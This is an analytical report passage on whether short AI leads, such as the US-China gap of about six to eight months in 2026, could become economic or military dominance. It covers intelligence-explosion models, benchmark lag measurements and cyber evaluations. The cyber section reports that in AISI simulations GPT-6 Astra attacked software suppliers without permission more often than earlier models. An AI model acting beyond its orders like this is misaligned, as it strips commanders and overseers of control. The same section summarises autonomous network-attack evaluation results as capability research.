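If leaks let a rival copy every advance within a month, the leader is effectively one month ahead, however far ahead it started, and the last column of the table applies. This helps the rival considerably, but copying at a constant speed isn't enough to stay level. To keep the leader's advantage below 2, the rival would have to copy each advance in less time than remains before T. Followers do better in Kokotajlo's corrected leak model, because shared ideas shrink the lead itself as research speeds up.

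It is uncertain whether spies could keep up. In the online discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one participant expected leaks to fall sharply once AI systems replaced human researchers, because nobody would be left to bribe or recruit and a rival with weaker AI would find hacking harder. But a company run by AI keeps its knowledge in files, and stealing the right one could give a rival all of its AI researchers. Aschenbrenner fears such a theft, which is a reason to doubt that automation would make secrets safe.

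Computing power limits every developer, including a leader with perfect security, because AI systems that do research run on chips, and so do their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only a tenth of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. If each new idea must be tested by experiment, adding more or faster AI researchers will eventually only make experiments wait longer for chips.

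AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half of the computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing, training would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress accelerates for a while and then stalls on the part that AI can't improve. Until progress stalled, a leader in a growth spurt would look like a leader in an intelligence explosion.

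### Forethought on outgrowing the world

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines how far such growth could spread beyond one laboratory. It distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or helps to build more chip factories. Better software can run on existing chips almost at once, whereas a new chip design has to be manufactured, and building a new factory takes longer still. A sudden lead is therefore most plausible in software. A company could keep a software explosion to itself, but it would need suppliers in several countries to build chips and factories.

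Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether the leader would need to fight at all. Tom Davidson, its author, starts with countries whose economies grow faster as they get bigger, because AI and robots let them turn output directly into more labour. In his simplest model, an economy that starts with output Y₀ reaches

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

This is the same curve as before, with T = 1/(kY₀), so starting larger has the same effect as starting earlier. A country that starts twice as large as its rival reaches T in half the time, and by then the rival has only doubled its output.

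The result changes once countries trade. Trading partners grow as one economy, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow a bloc containing the other three quarters. It would need to start with more than half, a share that the United States and its allies together already have. Davidson thought the United States could reach that share alone after gaining a large lead in AI, because Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

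He took up the objection that no country is self-sufficient, which was Hanson's main point in "Dreams of Autarky". In one of his examples, ending trade cuts everyone's output to a third. That would be ruinous at present rates of growth, but an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months. This is a reasonable answer if growth is that fast and the country can still make the machines that growth depends on. A country that can't make advanced chips might not recover that quickly.

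Davidson found copying much harder to dismiss. American companies would compete to sell their AI abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are abroad. An American AI might teach workers in Germany to build robots, and those robots would build more robots there. He expected that most of the new machines would, by default, end up outside the leading country. He tentatively concluded that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

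That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a lead of a few months. A government would have to start blocking exports before it could be sure how valuable its lead was, and its own companies would lose money immediately. If AI software then levelled off while factories still had years of growth ahead, followers would get AI of about the same quality and still have time to catch up in industry.

### RAND's conditions for a lasting economic lead

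In Davidson's model, the leader's size matters most. Sytsma (2026), in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, asks which kinds of feedback would make any lead grow. He defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a situation in which AI, investment and the use of AI in the economy reinforce one another and keep widening an initial lead. Without a large outside shock, the follower cannot realistically restore the balance in time. The term refers to the capacity to dominate, whether or not the leader would use it.

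The model follows three gaps between a leader and a follower: x in the quality of AI, z in how widely each side uses it, and h in computing hardware. All are logarithms of ratios, so zero means that the two sides are equal. After any temporary head start has ended, and while hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps change according to

dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = λ_z z + ρx

A negative λ means that a gap tends to close by itself, for instance because the follower copies the leader. The other two numbers, β and ρ, widen gaps. A large β means that developers learn how to improve their AI from its wide use, and a large ρ means that better AI is used more. The hardware gap follows a similar equation, dh/dt = λ_h h + μy, where y is the gap in income and μ measures how readily income turns into computing capacity.

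| Mechanism | How the lead reinforces itself | When the gap keeps widening |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Better AI speeds up AI research | λₓ > 0 |
| Development flywheel | Wider use improves AI, and better AI gets wider use | βρ > λₓλ_z |
| Hardware moat | Income from AI buys computing capacity, which allows wider use | βμ > λₓ(λ_h + μ) |

(The condition for the hardware moat applies when hardware limits the use of AI and investment responds quickly. The last two conditions matter when λₓ is negative.)

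Suppose the gaps in quality and use would each close at 20 per cent a year if nothing else happened, so that λₓλ_z is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, and the leader's advantage fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the advantage grows, even though the follower copies just as fast.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent of them, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. But about a fifth of the runs ended in convergence, whether the head start was three months or two years. The length of the head start affected how large the gap became but hardly affected whether it closed, because in the model's equations only the strength of the feedback determines whether the gap grows or shrinks.

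The percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight began with AI research reinforcing the leader's advantage, which always widens the gap in this model. These runs made up 96 per cent of those that reached the hundredfold gap. He set the upper limit of 0.50 by assuming that a quarter of the leader's software speed-up would survive copying by rivals, but how much would survive is the point in dispute. He says the results describe how the system behaves and are not forecasts.

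The model doesn't support a decisive lead within months either. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a companion post to the report, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about ten years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest cases took about three years. A much smaller gap might matter militarily, but the model tracks income and doesn't include military forces. It also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that its owners can control it.

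The companion post also discusses the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model, released in January 2025, seemed to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost despite American export controls. Many people took this as evidence that AI leads would always erode. Sytsma thinks it may show only that one route to dominance was temporarily blocked. An efficient model closes the gap in quality, but it doesn't give a country more data centres or get its companies to use AI. He adds that China might gain its own lead through construction and widespread use, even without the best models.

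This is a sensible warning against drawing broad conclusions from one release. It is weaker evidence for lasting dominance, because only 82 of the simulated runs reached a hundredfold gap without self-reinforcing research, and nearly all of those did so through the hardware moat. Most of the case for a decisive lead therefore depends on whether AI speeds up AI research enough.

### How much AI now speeds up AI research

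Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company's staff went from using chatbots for short pieces of code to agents that write and edit whole files. Its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But people still have to review the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review has become the bottleneck.

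Counting lines of code therefore exaggerates the gain in research. If writing code took half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, while everything else took as long as before, the researcher would work about 1.8 times as fast overall. The extra code may also be less valuable than the old.

Anthropic describes three possible futures, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Progress might stall, AI might keep making AI development more efficient while people decide the direction, or AI might take over its own improvement completely. Anthropic sees itself on the second path. It considers a stall unlikely because progress has not flattened, although shortages of energy or chips could cause one. Aschenbrenner's timetable assumes that AI has already taken over the research.

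An outside test produced more modest results. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, based the test on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR had six AI models try to improve a version that people had already heavily optimised, and the models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. Further gains were hard for people too, taking roughly 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent.

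Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI research is to speeding itself up without extra people or chips. They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. On their figures, making training about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to the score. They also assumed that increasing research effort by a given percentage raises efficiency by the same percentage, since both had roughly tripled each year. For progress to accelerate by itself, each extra point must then raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 per cent since coding agents appeared.

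If that is right, the feedback has about 60 per cent of the strength it needs, and progress would slow if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. A leader's progress would then be closer to the exponential curve than to the one that heads for infinity, and a three-month lead would give roughly the same advantage from one year to the next.

The estimate could easily be wrong, however, because it relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them and is sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues used a threefold gain in efficiency each year but cite another estimate of tenfold. With tenfold gains and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent is enough to pass it. Faster growth in effort pushes the threshold back up, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal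 coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also think the benefit of each extra point has been rising.

Passing the threshold would not necessarily produce better weapons. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve AI algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster, so AI may improve rapidly at such tasks but slowly at work that is harder to check. Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on the broad skills, because a drone that can reach and disable a submarine has to work at sea.

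METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration very loose. It lists possible bottlenecks, including data, chips and experiments, but finds overwhelming evidence for none of them and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Such an acceleration might also be hard to spot at first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, and finds that AI research can become self-amplifying before progress visibly speeds up. Fast progress can also come from more money and better researchers without self-amplification, so a rival watching only the pace of new models could mistake either situation for the other.

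## How long AI leads have lasted, 2023 to 2026

Several organisations have measured how long leads in AI have lasted. American companies have overtaken one another every few weeks, and the best Chinese models have mostly trailed the best American ones by four to nine months, depending on the test. Nobody knows whether AI will speed up AI research enough to make a lead of a few months decisive.

### Who has led, and for how long

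Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates its Epoch Capabilities Index from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). For each new top-scoring model, Epoch counted the days until a higher-scoring one came out. These are the six longest leads.

| Model | Developer | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 98 |
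| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 58 |

After GPT-4, 17 models led between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each.

Companies have led for longer than individual models, because a company's new model often overtakes its own older one. OpenAI's o1 took the top place from OpenAI's o1-mini, so the company led from September 2024 until late March 2025, more than six months. Its models led again from April to November 2025.

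Some changes at the top were also tiny. GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by half a point, although the uncertainty range around each score is nine or ten points wide. Epoch AI notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only clear improvements.

### Open-weight models

Anyone with the hardware can download and run an open-weight model, so a leader's rivals can use models at least as good as the best of these. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trailed the best closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, they took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which no model, open or closed, had been significantly better. The average lag was four months.

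That method favours the open-weight models. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the scores from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in as few as 5 per cent of the resamples. When they required it to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which also suggests a lag of about six months, since the best score rose by 11 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months and a gap of 7 points. So by this measure, open models have not been catching up.

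The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI models' hacking skills and found the opposite trend. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The strongest open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

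AISI tested GLM-5.2 in two ways. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months before it. In the second, models had to attack a simulated company network on their own. One of these exercises has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this result weaker evidence, because it has fewer such exercises and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it planned badly.

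Neither test is much evidence about what came next. In April 2026 two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and GLM-5.2 matched only the models that preceded those jumps. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested a newer Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest stages of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, a test on which the leading American models averaged 76 per cent.

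How far behind a model seems depends a good deal on who tests it. Four comparisons of GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June 2026, give different estimates of its lag.

| Test | American model that GLM-5.2 roughly matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
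| Epoch Capabilities Index | Gemini 3 Pro (GLM-5.2 scores slightly lower) | 7 months |

(The first row comes from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and the last is a calculation from Epoch's published scores.)

### The United States and China

The lag of open-weight models isn't quite the same as China's lag, because Chinese companies also keep some models closed. In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max had the highest score of any Chinese model on Epoch AI's index, and customers could use it only through Alibaba's servers. Readers can calculate the national gap directly from the scores Epoch publishes.

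| American model | Score | First Chinese model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8 months |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 150.5 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 6 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.4 | Qwen3.7-Max came within 0.3 points in May 2026 | 6 months to a near match |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 161.3 | None by mid-June 2026 | Unknown |

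These lags are approximate. In a slightly earlier edition of the index, GLM-5.1 scored just below GPT-5, which would add two weeks to the first lag.

Other estimates are similar. Inc. Russia reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, to be about eight months behind the leading American systems. The most recent figure is Epoch's estimate that Z.ai's newer GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Ahmed (2026) reports it in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a news analysis from late November, along with a warning that the gap could widen to nine months.

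Bloomberg Intelligence reached a very different conclusion in October, when it put the US lead over China at a record low of 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). The 3 per cent comes from LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

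A percentage like this is hard to interpret because scores bunch together when the best models approach full marks on a test, however much the models really differ. DeepSeek's model still lost about 14 per cent more marks than Anthropic's, and only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese. A score also doesn't show how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The best estimate of the overall gap for the end of 2026 is six to eight months, though the gap in individual skills may be several months shorter or longer.

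METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, the earlier formula gives a capability gap of a factor of 2 for a four-month lag, about 3.4 for seven months and about 4.8 for nine. When the leader's AI can reliably do eight-hour tasks, the AI of a rival seven months behind can do tasks of about two hours and twenty minutes, which is a real difference but not an obviously overwhelming one.

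### What public tests miss

Developers can train a model to do well on well-known tests without making it much better at anything else. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more than makers of closed models. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen. It found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. That estimate may be slightly high, because people who run private tests on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies, which may run the models badly. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, now keeps part of its test material secret to make such tuning harder.

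Public tests also miss models that are not publicly available. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. For those four months, anyone comparing released models would have underestimated OpenAI's lead. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but those that need to attract customers have less reason to.

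The number of copies each side can run also matters, and benchmark scores don't measure it. With about ten times as much computing power as China, the United States could run about ten times as many copies of an equally good model. China's cheaper models offset some of this advantage. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. But prices are a poor guide to how much computing each model uses, because Anthropic charges what its customers will pay and Chinese companies are fighting a price war.

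### DeepSeek-R1

The most famous case of a rival catching up began in September 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 models. These models worked through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering, which made them much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI did not publish its training method and hid most of the steps from users.

On 20 January 2025, four months after the first o1 models and about a month after the full version, DeepSeek released R1, which worked in the same way as o1 and performed about as well. DeepSeek gave its existing model, V3, problems whose answers a computer could check, and reinforced the reasoning that led to correct answers. It published both the method and the model. The news took about $1 trillion off the value of American technology shares, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026).

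Investors were alarmed mainly by the low cost of training. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) compares DeepSeek's $6 million in training costs with roughly $100 million for its American competitors. The $6 million covered only the final training run of V3, not salaries, failed experiments or chip purchases, and Abiri accepts that the whole effort probably cost far more. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia's H800s, American chips designed to comply with an early version of the export rules. R1 is good evidence that a rival can reproduce a secret method within months, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies could do without American hardware.

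R1 did not take the lead either. o1 stayed first on Epoch's index until late March, and OpenAI had announced o3 a month before R1 appeared. The improved R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025 scored five points below o3. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, even claim that nobody did any economically valuable work with R1. They think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 are different because these models can do many of the programming jobs that customers pay Anthropic for.

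### Other ways to catch up

Any laboratory can build on openly published work. Abiri cites a count in which two thirds of the large general-purpose models released in 2023 were open, up from 44 per cent a year earlier. A laboratory training a reasoning model in 2025 could start from DeepSeek's published method.

Training costs also fall quickly. Abiri reports that a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million to train in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could therefore have matched GPT-3 about two years later, just by waiting. The United States has roughly ten times China's computing power, so by the same arithmetic China should lag by about two years, but the actual lag is closer to half a year. One old model is weak evidence for a prediction, and DeepSeek's engineers were clearly very good at saving computing power. Still, the difference suggests that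 Chinese companies had other help.

Some of that help is distillation, or training on a better model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (SolaScript, *2028*, 2026). These are Anthropic's own numbers, and they don't show how much the copied answers improved anyone's model.

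Distillation can help a developer catch up, but it is a poor way to take the lead because somebody else has to build the better model first. It can also leave gaps in the copied model's abilities. The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker than American models at exploiting software flaws. American companies train their public models to refuse many requests for help with this, so a developer copying them would find few good answers to train on.

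Outright theft has so far been less important, at least among the cases that have become public. In 2023 an intruder broke into OpenAI's internal messages and read employees' discussions of its technology, but apparently did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. In March 2023 the parameters of Meta's LLaMA model leaked online a few days after Meta had offered them to selected researchers, and hobbyists soon produced many variants. But LLaMA was not the best model of its day, and GPT-4 appeared the same month. Stealing the parameters of a leading model today would save a thief far more time, and a government that did so would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

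People also carry knowledge from one company to another. The clearest case is Meta, which fell behind in 2025 when its Llama 4 models disappointed users. That summer it hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a new laboratory, which released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Muse Spark's score on Epoch's index put it about four months behind the leaders, and by September Meta was the third-ranked developer on Artificial Analysis's list. Meta could also afford enormous data centres, so its recovery was not due to the new staff alone. Employees move less freely between countries than between Californian companies, but Abiri points out that 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China.

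Finally, rivals can get access to restricted chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times has reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. This doesn't require smuggling, because American law controls where companies may sell the chips but not who uses them over the internet.

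### Anthropic's plan for a longer lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites both cases. It argues that Chinese companies have the talent, energy and data to compete but far too little computing power. In Anthropic's view, they have stayed within several months of the frontier only because of smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. If the United States and its allies closed those routes, they could "lock in a 12-24 month lead".

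The paper describes two possible versions of 2028. In the first, governments have acted. American models are one to two years ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't get comparable models until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and the United States can bargain with China over safety from a strong position. In the second, governments have left the loopholes open or relaxed the rules. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by using AI more widely in its economy and armed forces and selling it cheaply abroad. The second scenario fits Ding's account, in which the better inventor loses ground to a country that adopts the technology faster.

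If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, a leader 12 months ahead would have AI that could complete tasks 8 times as long as its nearest rival's could, and a leader 24 months ahead, 64 times as long. Both advantages are much larger than any that anyone has held since 2023.

Anthropic bases its confidence on chips. It cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and struggle to mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need. Another study estimates that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times China's computing power. Larger clusters of chips can train larger models and run more research experiments, so Anthropic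 expects the country with more chips to also lead in finding better methods.

The estimate of 12 to 24 months is plausible, and its upper end is roughly the lag you would expect from falling training costs for a rival with a tenth of the computing power. But Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, and it doesn't show how it arrived at the figure. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from Ding's newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of treating its beliefs about China as religious doctrine and ignoring evidence against them. That is a little unfair, because Anthropic's paper does discuss the objection that chip shortages push Chinese companies to innovate. Anthropic replies that these innovations haven't yet made up for the missing chips, and that further innovation takes a lot of computing power.

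The argument can be tested, because if stolen answers and borrowed chips keep China close, stopping them should lengthen the lag. The United States began tightening controls on both in 2026, and Ahmed's report of a possible nine-month gap in November is what Anthropic would expect. But that gap is still well short of 12 months, and a single forecast is not enough to establish a trend.

Companies can also lengthen a lead without government help. Withholding their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, prevents rivals from copying them through distillation, which requires querying the model. But it also gives up sales, which pay for the next generation of chips. Christiano made the same point to Kokotajlo in 2019 about projects that keep everything to themselves.

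### The case against a durable lead

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, wrote before Anthropic's paper but disputes its central assumption. He criticizes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that governments should drop safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that dropping the rules makes sense only if a short burst of speed produces a lasting lead.

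In January 2024 the best American model was 9.3 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers. By February 2025 the gap was 1.7 per cent, although American companies had attracted $109 billion in private investment in 2024 and Chinese ones only $9.3 billion. People who expect leads to last usually argue that few rivals can afford data centres that cost billions of dollars, that export controls keep the best chips from them, and that customers find it expensive to switch once they have built their work around one company's AI. Abiri answers that the gap closed anyway, and he thinks export controls may even have helped China by forcing its engineers to become more efficient. He concludes that countries which give up safety rules for speed accept permanent risks in exchange for an advantage that lasts months.

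Abiri's evidence has the same weakness as Bloomberg's. On MMLU, a long multiple-choice exam that he also cites, the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in 2024, largely because the best models were approaching the maximum score. Harder tests over the next two years show that the gap has neither closed nor clearly widened. Each American advance has reached China within a year, as Abiri would expect, but by then the Americans had advanced again, so their lead has persisted.

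Abiri grants that even a year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it brought a decisive strategic benefit. He and Anthropic disagree mainly about whether it would. A six-month lead matters little to national security if it is in writing office software, but it might matter a great deal if it makes one country the only one able to break into every other country's networks.

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that democracies could slow AI development for safety only as much as their lead over China allowed. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large that lead would have to be. None had a clear answer, and most of the policies they supported implied that a larger lead was always better. She thinks American anxiety about China has little to do with measured capabilities, since commentators have repeatedly announced that China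 was about to win even though evaluations kept putting Chinese models months behind.

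## Whether an AI lead becomes military superiority, 2025 to 2026

Nobody knows what an army could do with a lead of six to eight months in AI. The country with the best model still has to turn it into something that would change the outcome of a war, and most ways of doing so require factories, trials and trained people as well as chips.

### The steps from a model to a military advantage

A state that wants a new weapon has to design it, test it, build it in numbers, fit it into its existing forces and train people to use it. Even then, its leaders won't risk a war unless they believe the weapon will work in one.

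| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Calculations, drawings, software and paperwork | Experiments on materials that nobody understands well yet |
| Testing | Simulations and analysis of results | Flights, firings and sea trials |
| Production | Factory planning and control of machines | Buildings, machine tools, chips, fuel and explosives |
| Integration | Software that links old systems to new ones | Refitting ships and aircraft, and agreeing who commands what |
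| Training | Simulators, and programs that replace some operators | Exercises with whole units |
| Confidence | War games and searches for weaknesses | Trials against an enemy who is trying to defeat the weapon |

In 1948 the United States had finished the first two steps for its atomic bomb but was short of nearly everything it needed for the later ones. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but its navy long treated them as scouts for its battleships, while Japan and the United States saw that they could change naval war, as Chyba (2020) points out in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*.

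A technology leader might also have a decisive weapon but not trust it enough to use it. This could happen during what *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) calls a "trust gap", a period in which AI has become better than governments believe it is.

Slow conversion doesn't wipe out a lead by itself. Suppose the leader gets a model L months before its rival and needs M months to turn it into a usable force, while the rival needs N months. The leader then has the new force to itself for

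L + N − M months

If both countries convert equally fast, the leader's military head start equals its lead in models, L. But if L is 7 months, and the leader takes 36 months to convert while the rival takes 24, the rival is ready 5 months earlier. With leads as short as those since 2023, a moderate difference in how fast two countries build and reorganise can outweigh the lead in models. The lead would matter more if AI cut the whole process to a few months, because the difference between the two countries' conversion times would shrink too.

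Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. He looks at the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales, and 31 to 51 per cent on making and launching the product. AI could do much of the work in the first two categories, since engineers and office staff mostly think and write.

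On those figures, a rocket would be two to three times cheaper if research and administration were free. To make it ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut the cost of making and launching it by 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale answers that bought-in parts are expensive for the same reason as rockets. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. This argument is good for parts made in small numbers but weaker for a force of tens of thousands of interceptors, where design costs per unit are already low and most of the money goes on metal, propellant and assembly.

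### Cyber operations

Cyberattacks avoid most of the slow steps in turning an AI lead into military advantage, because the weapon is a program that costs almost nothing to copy and the data centres that would run it already exist. If a lead of months can become a military advantage before rivals react, it will probably happen first in cyberattacks.

The closest observed case began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected partners because of its hacking ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a large improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. In AISI's tests of a newer version, the model took over a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done, in 3 of 10.

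OpenAI soon reached this level of ability too. Its GPT-5.5 took over the corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, and Willison (2026) noted on 30 April that anyone could already use it. That was 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, although Anthropic had presumably had its own model for some time before announcing it.

Both companies are American, so their race shows little about a lead over China. The lag of four to seven months for open-weight models is a better guide. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models can complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated 8 months. At the faster rate, the lag means that the leader's AI can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as its follower's can. The gap may have been larger in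 the spring of 2026, because both new American models were well above the trend.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, concludes that this later OpenAI model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The model scored 52 per cent on evasion, nearly the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

A commander would also want attacks to stay within orders. In September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An attack that nobody ordered would be especially dangerous in a crisis between nuclear powers.

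The simulated networks are much easier targets than a defended military system. They are small, and the models begin with access to them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that nobody is actively defending them. Armed forces watch their most important networks, isolate some from the internet, and use software that outsiders have never seen. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Mythos Preview cannot reliably attack hardened networks on its own. AISI is building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

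The tests also let a model fail and start again, whereas a failed attack in wartime warns the victim. A thief who tries ten networks can be content with six, but a government that wants to paralyse an enemy may need all ten at once. If each attack has a 60 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, all ten will work about 0.6 per cent of the time.

The leader can also use its lead for defence. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their software before rivals had a model that could exploit those flaws. But some of those repairs protect everyone who uses the same software, including the leader's enemies.

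### Finding every warhead

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle for an AI leader to overcome, because a country with less advanced technology can still deter the leader if enough of its weapons would survive an attack to destroy some of the leader's cities.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue that AI probably won't take this ability away. They argued this in *Foreign Affairs* and, in November 2025, on the 80,000 Hours podcast. To remove it, they say, an attacker has to destroy all of a rival's weapons, stop the orders to launch them, or shoot down whatever the rival launches.

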